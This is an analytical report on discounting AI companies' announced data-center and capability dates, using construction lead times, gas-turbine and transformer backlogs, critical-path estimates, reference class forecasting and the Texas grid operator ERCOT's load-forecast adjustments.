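# Using infrastructure lead times to discount AI companies' timeline claims

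## Which company timelines can be checked against construction?

AI companies often announce dates for data centers, the buildings full of specialised chips on which AI systems run, and for what future AI systems will be able to do. A data center needs land, permits, electricity, cooling equipment and chips. Each of these has a lead time, which is the time from committing to a purchase or a building to having it in working order. A reader who knows the usual lead times can compare them with an announced date and discount the date, meaning adjust it to a later one, if it looks too early. The discount applies directly to dates for data centers, and it applies to dates for AI abilities to the extent that reaching those abilities depends on construction.

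### Project claims and capability claims

A project claim is a company's statement that a stated amount of physical capacity will be working by a stated date. Elon Musk made three on 25 September 2026, in a post about Colossus, the data centers that his company SpaceX runs in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*, Musk wrote that 220,000 GB300s, an Nvidia AI processor, would be "fully operational next week". Another 220,000 would follow in November and, "if we get lucky", a further 220,000 by late December. Each claim gives a number, a place and a rough date, so someone with access to the site could check all three in January.

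A capability claim is a company's statement that an AI system will be able to do a stated thing by a stated date. OpenAI made one in October 2025, when it set March 2028 as its date for an automated AI researcher. Even someone with inside access to the company would have trouble checking this claim, because its wording doesn't specify what would count as an automated AI researcher.

### What OpenAI has said about March 2028

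Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had set "internal goals" of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2025) also quoted his caveat that "we may totally fail at this goal". The only physical quantity Altman mentioned was hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), which he gave for the intern. He gave no hardware figure for the researcher, although the article applied the GPU figure to both.

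On the accompanying livestream, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described a tool that could form hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results with limited human supervision. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described this as a "fully autonomous" researcher running independent projects. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) still listed an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's main goals, but said of March 2028 only that the company believed internally that AI systems working alongside its staff may by then be doing "a significant fraction" of its research. Three months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tied the researcher to that date again, claiming "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028", with the stated aim of a system that works under human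 supervision.

In that September post, OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take an experienced human several days. It did not define the researcher. The closest thing to a definition came in April, when Pachocki said in a podcast interview, Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), that he would distinguish an intern from a full researcher by how long the system works mostly autonomously, or by how specific its instructions have to be. He gave no number for either. Fortune (2026) described the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions, but that is Fortune's interpretation and does not appear in OpenAI's post.

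This leaves open the length of the tasks, the success rate, the share of research, the amount of supervision, whether internal use is enough, and who decides. If AI agents did a third of OpenAI's research work in March 2028 and a person approved every experiment, OpenAI could fairly claim that its June 2026 wording had come true. It would still have missed the standard of a fully autonomous researcher, and nobody could tell by how many months.

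### From money to capability

Both kinds of claim depend on the same sequence of steps, but a capability claim depends on more of them. A company raises money or signs a lease, and someone orders equipment such as transformers, turbines and chips. The site needs buildings and a power supply. It is energized once it has a live connection and permission to draw electricity, though it may still lack working chips until technicians install and test them. Researchers then have compute, the computing capacity for training, experiments and running models. They can use some of it for a training run, the long calculation that produces a model. The company then tests the model and may release it, which is when outsiders can first find out what it can do.

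A small developer avoids most of this by renting. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that developers can rent up to roughly $30 million of compute. Developers who want more than that buy their own chips. At $10 billion to $30 billion they need very large data centers and new power plants, and at around $300 billion they need new chip factories. Epoch uses "lead time" for the whole period from planning a model to deploying it, which is longer than the period the term covers here, and acknowledges that the start and end points are vague. For a chip factory, Epoch's lead time starts when investors can credibly signal that they will pay and ends somewhere between the first output and full production. A company that calls a data center "operational" could likewise mean anything from first output to full production.

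Several steps also run side by side, as at Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI. Ashraf's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Oracle and its partners have moved ahead with the buildings, which do not need the air-quality permit that the on-site power plant needs. The firm responsible for the power gave up its right to a decision by 23 November 2026 because it might otherwise have been refused the permit. Progress on the buildings is therefore weak evidence of when the campus will open. The opening date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, which at Jupiter may well run through the permit.

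Outsiders can follow the physical steps much better than the later ones:

| Step | What outsiders can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Securities filings, announced loans and leases | Many of the terms on which a party can withdraw |
| Equipment orders | Suppliers' total backlogs (orders accepted but not yet delivered) | Which buyer holds which place |
| Power | Grid applications, utility filings, air permits | Whether the applicant means to build |
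| Buildings | Satellite images, building permits | Work indoors |
| Energized capacity | Cooling equipment, company statements | How much power the site really draws |
| Installed chips | Company statements, some filings | How many chips work, and for whom |
| Training run | Almost nothing | Start, size, pauses, failures |
| Released model | The release | Models the company keeps back |
| Capability | Independent tests of released models | Performance of internal systems |

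Cooling equipment provides the best outside evidence of how much power a data center can handle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a public database of large sites. Epoch's staff measure chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images, infer each site's power capacity, and check the result against permits and company disclosures. A site's total power capacity is about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment. This method gives a good measure of what a site could run, but it doesn't show whether the chips have been installed. Epoch also notes that companies often leave unclear when each phase of a campus will open.

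Abilene, the Texas campus of OpenAI's Stargate program, is one of the most closely watched sites, but its status is still partly estimated. Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. Epoch estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, but Oracle has not confirmed this.

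Applications for grid power can also mislead. Kern puts the queue of large customers asking the Texas grid operator for a connection at 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. The state's chief utility regulator has said that much of that load will never arrive, and Texas now makes applicants disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. An application is public evidence of little more than a request for power. Company accounts are more direct evidence of installed hardware. Heffernan cites a SpaceX quarterly filing that reports 1.4 gigawatts of "nameplate compute draw" at the end of June 2026. This figure is the number of installed chips multiplied by the power each one draws, regardless of whether or how they are being used.

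A data center's workload can change in a week. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its newest model, to higher-security research environments. OpenAI reported that in the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by a further 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. Overhead images of the data center would not have shown this change. Similar changes may follow, since Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI will withhold further scaling as needed, and expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. OpenAI could therefore miss its March 2028 target even if every building is finished on time.

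Evidence about the capability itself also comes mostly from the company. OpenAI's second report under the title it had used in September, *Research acceleration* (2026), has figures up to October. It reports that agents complete on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figure is useful and bears directly on the 2028 target, but OpenAI chose the tasks, the measure and when to publish.

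### Three forms of discount

A reader can state a discount as a delay, as a share of the announced capacity, or as a probability of meeting the announced date. Here Q is the announced capacity, D is the announced date, and T is the date on which all of Q is working. A delay of d means that T = D + d. A share s means that only s × Q is working on D. A probability p is the chance that T falls on or before D.

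People treat these as if they were interchangeable. In an invented example, the owner of a campus announces 1,000 megawatts for 1 January 2028. The last two columns are in megawatt-years (one megawatt running for one year).

| Discount | Working on 1 January 2028 | Total over 2028 | Total over 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 MW | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Six months late | 0 MW | 500 | 1,000 |
| Half the size | 500 MW | 500 | 500 |
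| 40% likely on time | 1,000 MW with probability 0.4, otherwise unknown | 400 to nearly 1,000 on average | 400 to 1,000 on average |

"Six months late" and "half the size" produce the same total in 2028 but different totals in every later year. A developer planning a training run that needs 800 megawatts at one site would start in July if the site were six months late, but could never do the run there if it were half the size. "40% likely on time" is the least informative of the three because it leaves out what happens in the other 60% of cases. The expected total for 2028 is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 917, or about 950 megawatt-years, if failure means opening a month late, but 400 if it means that the owner abandons the site.

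The difference also separates slippage, where projects finish late, from attrition, the share of announced capacity that is never built. Published figures often combine the two. The Week's *Data centers* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only 50% of planned data-center capacity may be completed in the near term. The other half could be finished a year late or never built, and a forecaster would want to know which.

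Share is harder to apply to a capability claim than delay or probability. Half of an automated researcher has no meaning until someone names a unit, such as the fraction of research tasks the system completes. Delay and probability can be used if the claim is precise enough for people to agree on whether it has come true.

### Why announced dates tend to be early

A discount makes sense only if announced dates err mostly in one direction. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran over. They called this tendency the planning fallacy. Planners work from what Kahneman later called the inside view. They estimate how long each step of their particular project will take and add up the estimates, so the total leaves out trouble that nobody thought of.

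Suppose a data center needs its building, power and chips, and each has an 80% chance of being ready by the announced date. If the three are independent, the chance that all are ready is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Delays often share a cause, such as a shortage of electricians, which raises that chance somewhat, but it remains well below the 80% that each contractor can honestly report.

The remedy is the outside view, in which the forecaster sets the plan aside and bases the prediction on how a set of similar past projects, called the reference class, turned out. Kahneman's example was a team he had assembled in Israel to write a school curriculum. Its members expected to take one and a half to two and a half years. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He had not used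 this information in his own estimate. The team finished eight years later. One story is weak evidence, but Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross found the same bias in a 1994 study of students writing honours theses, who predicted 34 days on average and took about 56.

Plans for large data centers can be compared with a reference class of earlier projects, though the class is young and the result depends on which projects are included. Builders with unusual records, such as Musk, may need a separate class, and so may novices. First-time developers account for almost half of the US pipeline, according to a Bloomberg columnist cited in The Week. Nobody has finished an automated AI researcher, so an outside view of the March 2028 date has to rely on other cases, such as the earlier capability dates that AI companies set for themselves.

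The planning fallacy is an honest mistake, but companies can also announce early dates because doing so helps them persuade lenders, attract researchers who want to be there when it happens, and support a request for a place in the queue for electricity. A developer who asks three utilities for the same gigawatt does so deliberately, to improve the chance that one will agree.

The evidence that fundraising shaped OpenAI's date is circumstantial. The company announced the target in the same week as a restructuring that opened new avenues for raising capital (Shah, 2025, *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*). On the same occasion, Altman set out plans for about 30 gigawatts of compute at a cost of about $1.4 trillion, and said any faster expansion would depend on confidence in future models and on revenue. Investors who believe OpenAI will build the AI researcher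 have a reason to pay for the compute it needs. Altman said he shared the target because the public has an interest in knowing the company's goals, which is compatible with a fundraising motive.

Either way, he called it a goal. A manager may set a goal that staff have a one-in-four chance of reaching because the attempt is worthwhile, and no one has been deceived if they miss it. A forecast gives the most likely date, but reporters tend to present goals as forecasts. The Information, for example, described the two OpenAI dates as a "very specific prediction". OpenAI has published no probability for March 2028, so a reader who moves the date back by a year may be correcting the company's optimism, or may only be arriving at what its staff privately expect.

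## How long does it take to turn money into working compute?

Lead time depends mostly on how much compute a company wants. In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated a lead time for each level of spending, from renting chips to building new chip factories. Their estimates are a good starting point, although the queue for gas turbines has grown much longer since then.

### The 2025 lead-time table

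Edelman and Ho asked what holds a developer up at each level of spending, and how long it takes to get past that obstacle.

| Main obstacle | Investment in compute | Lead time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 | Google's cloud service needs three days' notice at most |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 years | Meta took six months to add 10,000 processors |
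| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years | Typical construction times |
| Building a very large data center and power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years | Campuses with schedules of two to five years; US power plants that took two to six |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | 12 to 18 months' wait for tools, then installation |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | 2.5 to 3 years of construction, plus permits |

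These figures are judgements based on a handful of cases, and Edelman and Ho leaned towards short times in several rows. They chose two to three years for power plants because they thought AI companies' demand might remove some of the usual obstacles. They also stayed near the low end for very large data centers because a contractor can work on several buildings at once. Federal environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, but Edelman and Ho expected the political climate to make reviews less of an obstacle for new chip factories.

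The dollar amounts convert roughly to electrical power. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how the institute estimated data-center capacity as of December 2026, gives a typical capital cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. At that rate, the top of the fourth row corresponds to a campus of about 1 GW, and the last row to about 10 GW.

Edelman and Ho's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds around a year to the lead time. A rough calculation from the table gives a similar figure, about 1.2 years for each tenfold increase in spending. The midpoint of the buying row on a log scale is about $170 million, with a lead time of half a year. At $300 billion, about 3.2 tenfold increases later, the lead time is about four and a half years.

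They are more confident about the direction of this effect than about its size. Near the end of the essay, they write that lead times might increase by only 4 months "instead of 8 months" for each tenfold step. Neither figure matches the year they gave at the start, so anyone using the rule should probably allow for four months to a year. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence on how far extra money can shorten a lead time, and that they may have missed obstacles such as a shortage of trained workers.

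Federal Reserve staff have published data that allow a partial check. Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, compared the cost of American data centers with their construction times and fitted this formula, where ln is the natural logarithm:

months from start to completion = 19.15 + 2.15 × ln(cost in billions of dollars)

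A $1 billion project takes about 19 months by this formula, and each tenfold rise in cost adds 2.15 × ln(10), or about 5 months. That is less than half of the year that Edelman and Ho estimate for the same rise, but the formula covers only construction, whereas their estimate includes the power plants and chip factories that projects need once they are big enough. The formula gives about 26 months for a $30 billion campus, but it is least reliable for the biggest sites, because half of the projects above $250 million in the data cost less than $480 million.

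### From bare ground to a gigawatt

For projects above $250 million, Brandsaas and colleagues found a median of 9 months from the first recorded plan to the start of construction, and 18 months from then to completion. One in ten spent at least 37 months in planning, and one in ten took at least 35 months to build. The construction figures come from only 48 projects, in records that go back to 2003, so few of them can have resembled a modern AI campus.

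Epoch follows the largest campuses individually. For each one, Epoch AI's analysts record three dates:

- Construction begins when satellite images or local permits show land clearing or building work.
- First operation is the earliest sign of a live electrical load, or of a finished building with its cooling and power equipment in place.
- The 1 GW date is the earliest point at which the buildings on the campus together have at least 1 GW of total facility power, even if the owner plans to add more.

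Satellite images can't show work under a finished roof. Epoch therefore assumes that a site first operates 150 days after its roof is complete, its estimate of the typical time to fit out the interior, install server racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, the analysts postpone the date until they see the equipment. For sites with no better evidence, the gap between roof and first operation is an assumption, so Epoch's dates for them can't show whether fitting-out is getting faster.

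In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that data centers take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW from the start of construction. The 1 GW dates it listed were still forecasts for 2026, and the shortest time, 12 months, was xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site, so using that figure to check whether a company's schedule is realistic would be circular. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* described the largest sites as going from empty land to operational in under two years. "Operational" is a looser standard than 1 GW, since a campus can start running with one building.

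Epoch AI's power estimates are good enough to distinguish a large site from a small one, but they leave some doubt about when a site reached 1 GW. Where Epoch could compare its cooling-based estimates with another source, they fell between 77% and 118% of the reference value. It expects about 80% of its estimates of IT power, the electrical capacity of a site's computing equipment, to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For a campus that adds a building every few months, an error that large could move the 1 GW date by several months. Permits and sharp images also become available at irregular intervals, so a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time anyone records that it has passed 1 GW.

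Epoch's choice of projects is a bigger problem for anyone using these times as lead times. Its database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval: 30% to 79%), and it lists a planned site only if construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely. If a developer commits its money and then spends three years looking for power before clearing any land, the construction time leaves out those three years of lead time.

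Construction itself may be getting faster. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, studied 138 American projects due to open in 2025. Its *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) reports that the median build was five months shorter than older planning models assume, and that large sites finished as quickly as small ones. The second finding conflicts with the Federal Reserve formula, in which more expensive projects take longer. SynMax's data are more recent, but 94% of its sample consists of large campuses, which leaves few small ones for comparison. SynMax also leaves extreme delays out of its medians, publishes no absolute durations and sells the forecasts that it recommends to planners.

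### How to turn a backlog into a waiting time

Manufacturers publish their order books more often than their delivery times. A reader can estimate the wait for a new order by dividing the backlog by yearly output:

waiting time in years = orders ahead in the queue ÷ yearly output

Suppose a manufacturer has orders for 80 GW of turbines and makes 20 GW a year. A new customer waits 80 ÷ 20 = 4 years. If instead a quarter of the orders lapse and factory expansion raises average output to 30 GW a year, only 60 GW is left ahead of the new customer, and the wait is 60 ÷ 30 = 2 years. The same backlog can therefore mean a wait of two or four years, depending on how many orders are firm and how fast output grows.

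The best-documented real case is GE Vernova (2026), an American maker of gas turbines and grid equipment. Its total for gas turbines under contract combines firm orders with slot reservations, which secure a customer's place in the production schedule before a firm order. The total was 62 GW in September 2025, according to a company filing, and rose to 100 GW by the end of March 2026 and 116 GW by the end of June. By the end of September 2026 it was 122 GW, almost double the figure a year earlier, according to Boursorama's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats*.

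The company said in July that it was on track to reach an output of 20 GW a year by the third quarter of 2026, and then 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. The table below applies different assumptions to the 122 GW for a customer who joined the queue on 1 October 2026. The rows with rising output assume 22 GW in 2027, 27 GW in 2029 and 30 GW a year after 2030, to fill the gaps between the company's targets.

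| Assumption | Wait | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Output stays at 20 GW a year | 6.1 years | November 2032 |
| Output rises as planned | 4.7 years | June 2031 |
| Output rises as planned and a quarter of contracts lapse | 3.7 years | June 2030 |
| Output stays at 12 GW a year | 10.2 years | December 2036 |

The last row uses 12 GW a year because that was GE Vernova's recent shipping pace. Jaffe (2026) quotes its chief executive, Scott Strazik, as saying that the company shipped 3 GW in a quarter when it signed contracts for 20 GW.

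The delivery slots on sale fit the second row best. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reported in July that GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* reported that late in the year the company was selling slots for 2030 and 2031 and offering several for 2032. Strazik also said that having 150 GW under contract at the end of 2027 would effectively mean being sold out through 2032. On the rising-output schedule, the company would deliver 141 GW from 2028 to 2032, close to his 150 GW.

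The calculation matches GE Vernova's own planning, but the company could be wrong, because its factory expansion could slip like any other project. MarketBeat reports that GE Vernova expects to have about 80% of the additional factory equipment in place by the end of 2027. It also reports that new machines usually take another six to twelve months to reach their planned output, which leaves some slack before 2030.

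It is harder to judge how many contracts will lapse. GE Vernova expects at least 90 GW of the 150 GW to be firm orders by the end of 2027, and most of the rest to be reservations, which customers may find easier to give up. Developers abandoned 30% of the large data-center plans that Brandsaas and colleagues studied, so a lapse rate of a quarter is plausible for turbines meant for such projects. That rate is probably too high for GE Vernova's whole queue, because the company also sells to customers with no connection to data centers. Some data-center buyers have also committed a lot of money. SoftBank, for example, has paid more than half the price of nearly 8 GW of equipment for a site in Ohio.

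The formula estimates the wait for a new order, so it doesn't apply to AI companies that have already reserved turbines. GE Vernova expects shipments of SoftBank's order for the Ohio site to pick up in 2028 and 2029, well before a customer who signs now could expect a turbine. A developer that reserved its turbines in 2024 or 2025 has a delivery date in its contract, and that date is much better evidence than the size of the backlog.

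Other suppliers also have long queues. Jaffe gives 69 GW for Siemens Energy in Germany and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines. Rhein-Zeitung's *Energietechnik* reports that Siemens Energy's total backlog is €164 billion, or 3.7 years of sales at its yearly revenue of €44.2 billion. This is a weaker measure than gigawatts of turbines, because it also includes grid equipment and other products with different delivery times.

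A developer at the back of GE Vernova's queue will probably wait longer for the turbine alone than the two to three years that Edelman and Ho allowed for the whole power plant.

### Transformers, grid connections and chips

A data center also needs transformers, which change the voltage of its electricity supply, and switchgear, which controls and protects the circuits. GE Vernova's Electrification division sells both. wallstreet-online's *Gewaltiger Rückenwind für Siemens Energy* puts the division's backlog at $42.2 billion after the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue in that quarter was $3.9 billion, according to finanzen.ch's *GE Vernova Q3 Profit, Revenue Rise; Raises 2026 Outlook* (2026). At that rate, or $15.6 billion a year, the backlog equals about 2.7 years of revenue.

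That figure is a rough proxy, not a quoted delivery time, because the division also builds high-voltage transmission links, including one in India worth $1.5 billion, and such large projects can stay in the order book for years. The division's revenue was 51% higher than a year earlier, and if sales over the next few years averaged 50% above their current level, the estimated wait would fall to 1.8 years. But data centers are adding to demand. By July 2026, their orders for the year had passed $5 billion, more than double the 2025 total.

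Grid connections don't fit the formula, because a grid operator has no steady yearly output to divide by and many applicants will never build. Waits also vary widely by location. Archdesk's guide to data-center construction gives about 8 years in London and 10 in Amsterdam for a new 50 MW site. These figures come from the property firm JLL by way of another company, so they are approximate, and they can't be assumed to hold in Texas or Ohio. But a developer who needed a new connection in London or Amsterdam would have to plan around that wait first.

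Chip supply can also delay a project. Edelman and Ho's half-year figure for buying chips applies when the supplier can make enough. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that sit right beside it, and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory on a shared base. The 2025 table has no row for either, although a shortage of one would stop finished chips from shipping even if the factory had made plenty of processors.

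The last two rows of the table apply if chipmakers need more capacity. Upgrading existing factories depends largely on tools from ASML, a Dutch company, which took 12 to 18 months to deliver them in 2025. Edelman and Ho estimate about two years in total, including time to install the tools and raise the share of chips that work. New factories become necessary at a much larger scale. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, made one to two million H100s in 2024, while a $300 billion investment could require tens or hundreds of millions of processors. TSMC also divides its output among several AI companies, so we can't infer from one developer's budget how many chips it will get.

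### The earliest date for one site

Because many of the steps run side by side, adding up all the waiting times would give too late a date. To find the critical path, a forecaster takes the longest of the steps that run in parallel and then adds the steps that can only start afterwards:

earliest finish = start date + longest parallel branch + later steps

A hypothetical developer commits money on 1 October 2026 to a 1 GW campus in the United States with its own gas-fired power plant. The developer has no place in any queue. The durations below come from the sources already described.

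| Parallel branch | Duration | Ready |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and construction | 9 + 18 = 27 months | January 2029 |
| Transformers and switchgear | About 32 months | June 2029 |
| Gas turbines | About 57 months | June 2031 |
| Chips | 6 months | When needed, if ordered in time |

The turbines take the longest, and after they arrive the developer still has to get its chips working. Epoch assumes that chips come into use one quarter after they are sold, so the calculation adds three months and gives September 2031, five years after the commitment. It doesn't add Epoch's 150 days, which start when the roof is finished. The Federal Reserve's construction time already includes the work from that point to completion, so adding both would count some of the fitting-out twice.

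Suppose the same developer had reserved turbines for delivery by mid-2028. The transformers and switchgear would then take the longest, and the earliest opening date would be September 2029, two years earlier than before. If the developer had secured that equipment too, construction would set the date, at April 2029. The five months that SynMax found would matter only in this last case, where they would move the opening to November 2028.

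Even September 2031 is the earliest date these durations allow, not the most likely one. The calculation leaves out the air permit, the gas pipeline, assembling the power plant around the delivered turbines, and testing. Some of this can happen while the developer waits, but anything that has to come afterwards pushes the date back.

The calculation also treats each duration as certain, which makes the result too early on average. Suppose two parallel steps each have an independent, even chance of taking 24 or 36 months. Each takes 30 months on average, but the project has to wait for the slower one. That one takes 36 months in three cases out of four, so the average wait is 33 months. More branches or wider ranges widen this gap. One in ten large projects took 35 months or more to construct. In the case with reserved turbines, a construction time of 35 months would make the building the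 longest branch and move the opening from September 2029 to September 2030.

The bound holds only for a project that gets its equipment and buildings at about the usual pace, because the inputs are medians and estimates, not the fastest times achieved. One in ten large projects in the Federal Reserve data took 10 months or less to build, and xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Some developers also find ways around the turbine queue.

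The calculation is most useful for announced dates that fall before the earliest date it gives. If the hypothetical developer announced its campus for the end of 2028, it would need turbines about two and a half years sooner than a new customer could expect them. A reader could then look for an earlier supply contract or another source of power, and treat the date as doubtful if they found neither. If the developer announced 2033 instead, the calculation would give no reason to move the date, but it wouldn't show that the developer was likely to meet it.

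## How is a discount computed from the record of earlier announcements?

To estimate a campus's likely opening date, not just its earliest one, a forecaster has to look at how earlier promises turned out. The standard method is reference class forecasting, which Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, developed from Kahneman and Tversky's outside view. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, began applying a version of it to data centers in 2025. Its discounts are unusually well documented, but one of them probably doesn't measure what its users assume.

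### From past projects to a probability

Flyvbjerg described the method in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). In practice a forecaster has to:

1. choose a class of past projects that resemble the new one and are numerous enough to give meaningful statistics;
2. record what each owner promised and what happened, including the projects that nobody finished;
3. sort the outcomes to see what share of projects finished within each length of delay;
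4. place the new project in that distribution, near the middle unless there is evidence that it is better or worse than the rest.

Suppose that, of ten campuses of equal size, nine opened 0, 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 18 months late and one never opened. This record gives all three forms of discount. Two in ten opened on time, so the probability of meeting the date is 20%. Half opened within five months of it and eight within a year, so a forecaster who wants 80% confidence should add 12 months. One in ten was never built, so no added delay gives more than 90% confidence. Averaging only the nine that opened would give a delay of six months and leave out the risk of abandonment.

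The realization rate of these ten campuses is 20% on the promised date and 80% a year later, so a published rate means little without its cut-off date.

One of the first uses of the method was a 2004 review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh, where it was applied to cost instead of delay. The reviewers didn't need to know what would go wrong in Edinburgh, because they used the overruns of past rail projects. Half of the projects in the reference class had overrun their budgets by 40% or less, and 80% by 57% or less. The tram line had a base estimate of £255 million, so a budget with an even chance of being enough was 255 × 1.40 = £357 million, and one with an 80% chance was 255 × 1.57 = £400 million.

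In the fourth step, a developer may bring back the inside view by arguing that its campus belongs with the two that opened on time because it already has its turbines. That argument holds only if past projects with turbines in hand did better than the others. Checking this requires splitting the class, which leaves fewer projects in each part.

### ERCOT's 2025 discount

ERCOT forecasts peak demand to plan power lines and check that there will be enough generation. Utilities tell ERCOT about the new large loads they will connect, such as data centers and factories. Under a 2023 state law and the rules that followed, they can include projects without a signed connection agreement. For transmission planning, ERCOT has to accept a utility officer's letter vouching for such a project.

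The forecast grew quickly under these rules. Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025) told ERCOT's board in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* that utilities had listed 281 officer-letter projects for 2030, up from 92 a year earlier. Part of the rise came from better reporting, since 17 utilities answered in 2025 and only 7 in 2024. Expected data-center growth for 2030 rose from about 30 GW to 78 GW.

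ERCOT responded with three adjustments, each based on its own records:

| Adjustment | Projects affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delay by 180 days | All new large loads | Loads due in 2022–2024 entered service about 220 days late on average |
| Cut to 49.8% | New data centers | Load at data centers due in 2022–2024 was 49.8% of the requested amount |
| Cut to 55.4% | Officer-letter loads | 55.4% of the load due in 2024 was in service by February 2025 |

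ERCOT applies both cuts to a data center with only an officer's letter. For a 100 MW request, it counts 100 × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW, starting half a year after the announced date. For the same request, it counts 49.8 MW for a data center with a signed contract and 55.4 MW for a factory with an officer's letter. Utility Dive reported that the adjustments lowered expected grid-wide peak demand for 2030 from 208 GW to 138 GW.

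ERCOT's method reduces each record to an average, so it falls short of a full reference class forecast. An average delay of 220 days could mean that nearly every project was seven months late, or that two-thirds were on time and the rest almost two years late. A company that needs its campus by a fixed date would plan very differently in the two cases, but it can't get the probability of meeting that date from ERCOT's factors.

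The February 2025 cut-off probably also makes ERCOT count some delays twice. A project due on 1 December 2024 that ran 220 days late would have opened in July 2025, so in February it would have been part of the missing 44.6%. ERCOT also moves every project back by 180 days. It therefore counts some late capacity both as delayed and as never arriving, which makes the discount too large for officer-letter projects.

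### Three discounts for the same data center

ERCOT applied different factors to the same projects depending on the forecast's purpose. The table shows the result for a 100 MW data center in each case.

| Purpose | Delay | With a signed contract | With an officer's letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that there is enough generation | 180 days | 49.8 MW | 27.6 MW |
| Planning power lines | None | 100 MW | 27.6 MW |
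| Budgeting ERCOT's fee income | 365 days | 49.8 MW | About 10 MW |

The planning version comes from *2025 RTP Load Update* (Haesler, 2025). The last row applies to energy sold over time instead of peak demand, because ERCOT charges its fee on energy. ERCOT counted only 20% of officer-letter energy in that forecast, so the result is about 10 (100 × 0.498 × 0.20), assuming both cuts apply.

ERCOT said it chose the harsh fee factors because it wanted a conservative funding base. If it overestimates demand, it will collect less than it budgeted. In transmission planning, underestimating demand is the more serious mistake, because new data centers could be left waiting for a line that nobody has started. That may be why ERCOT dropped the delay and counted contracted projects in full.

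A forecaster with a full distribution of outcomes can make this trade-off explicit:

percentile to plan for = cost of too little ÷ (cost of too little + cost of too much)

If each missing megawatt costs three times as much as each unused one, the planner should prepare for the 75th percentile of demand, since 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. If the costs are reversed, the planner should prepare for the 25th percentile. ERCOT did not derive its factors this way, but anyone who uses one of them also accepts a judgement about whether it is worse to prepare for too little demand or too much.

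The Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates ERCOT, approved the planning version for one year in June 2025. S&P Global (2025) reported that commissioner Courtney Hjaltman had tried to apply the percentages herself and got different results. "I don't know what math ERCOT is working with," she said. The article describes the projects as discounted "by 48% or 55%", which may partly explain the difference. ERCOT cut officer-letter loads *to* 55.4%, a reduction of 44.6%, and cut data centers with such letters by 72.4%. By then it had also restored contracted projects to full size, so no single percentage could reproduce its total.

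### Does 49.8% measure construction?

ERCOT described 49.8% as the load of recent data centers relative to what they had requested. Another ERCOT presentation suggests that the figure measures how much power finished sites use, though many readers would take it to mean that developers built about half of what they had promised.

*ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) includes a table of data centers that were already energized in February 2025. Their approved capacity was 2,805 MW and their highest observed draw was 1,397 MW, a ratio of 49.8%. The table lists "highest utilization" as 50.20%, but this is the unused share, so the label is probably a mistake. ERCOT has not confirmed that its factor comes from these two numbers, but their ratio matches it to three digits, and they come from the same month as the data behind the officer-letter factor.

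Later research found similar power use. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, from ERCOT and the consultancy DNV, studied meter readings from 54 Texas sites for a new ERCOT forecast. At sites that had operated for at least four and a half years, peak draw rose for a year or two and then levelled off at an average of 40% to 50% of the approved connection.

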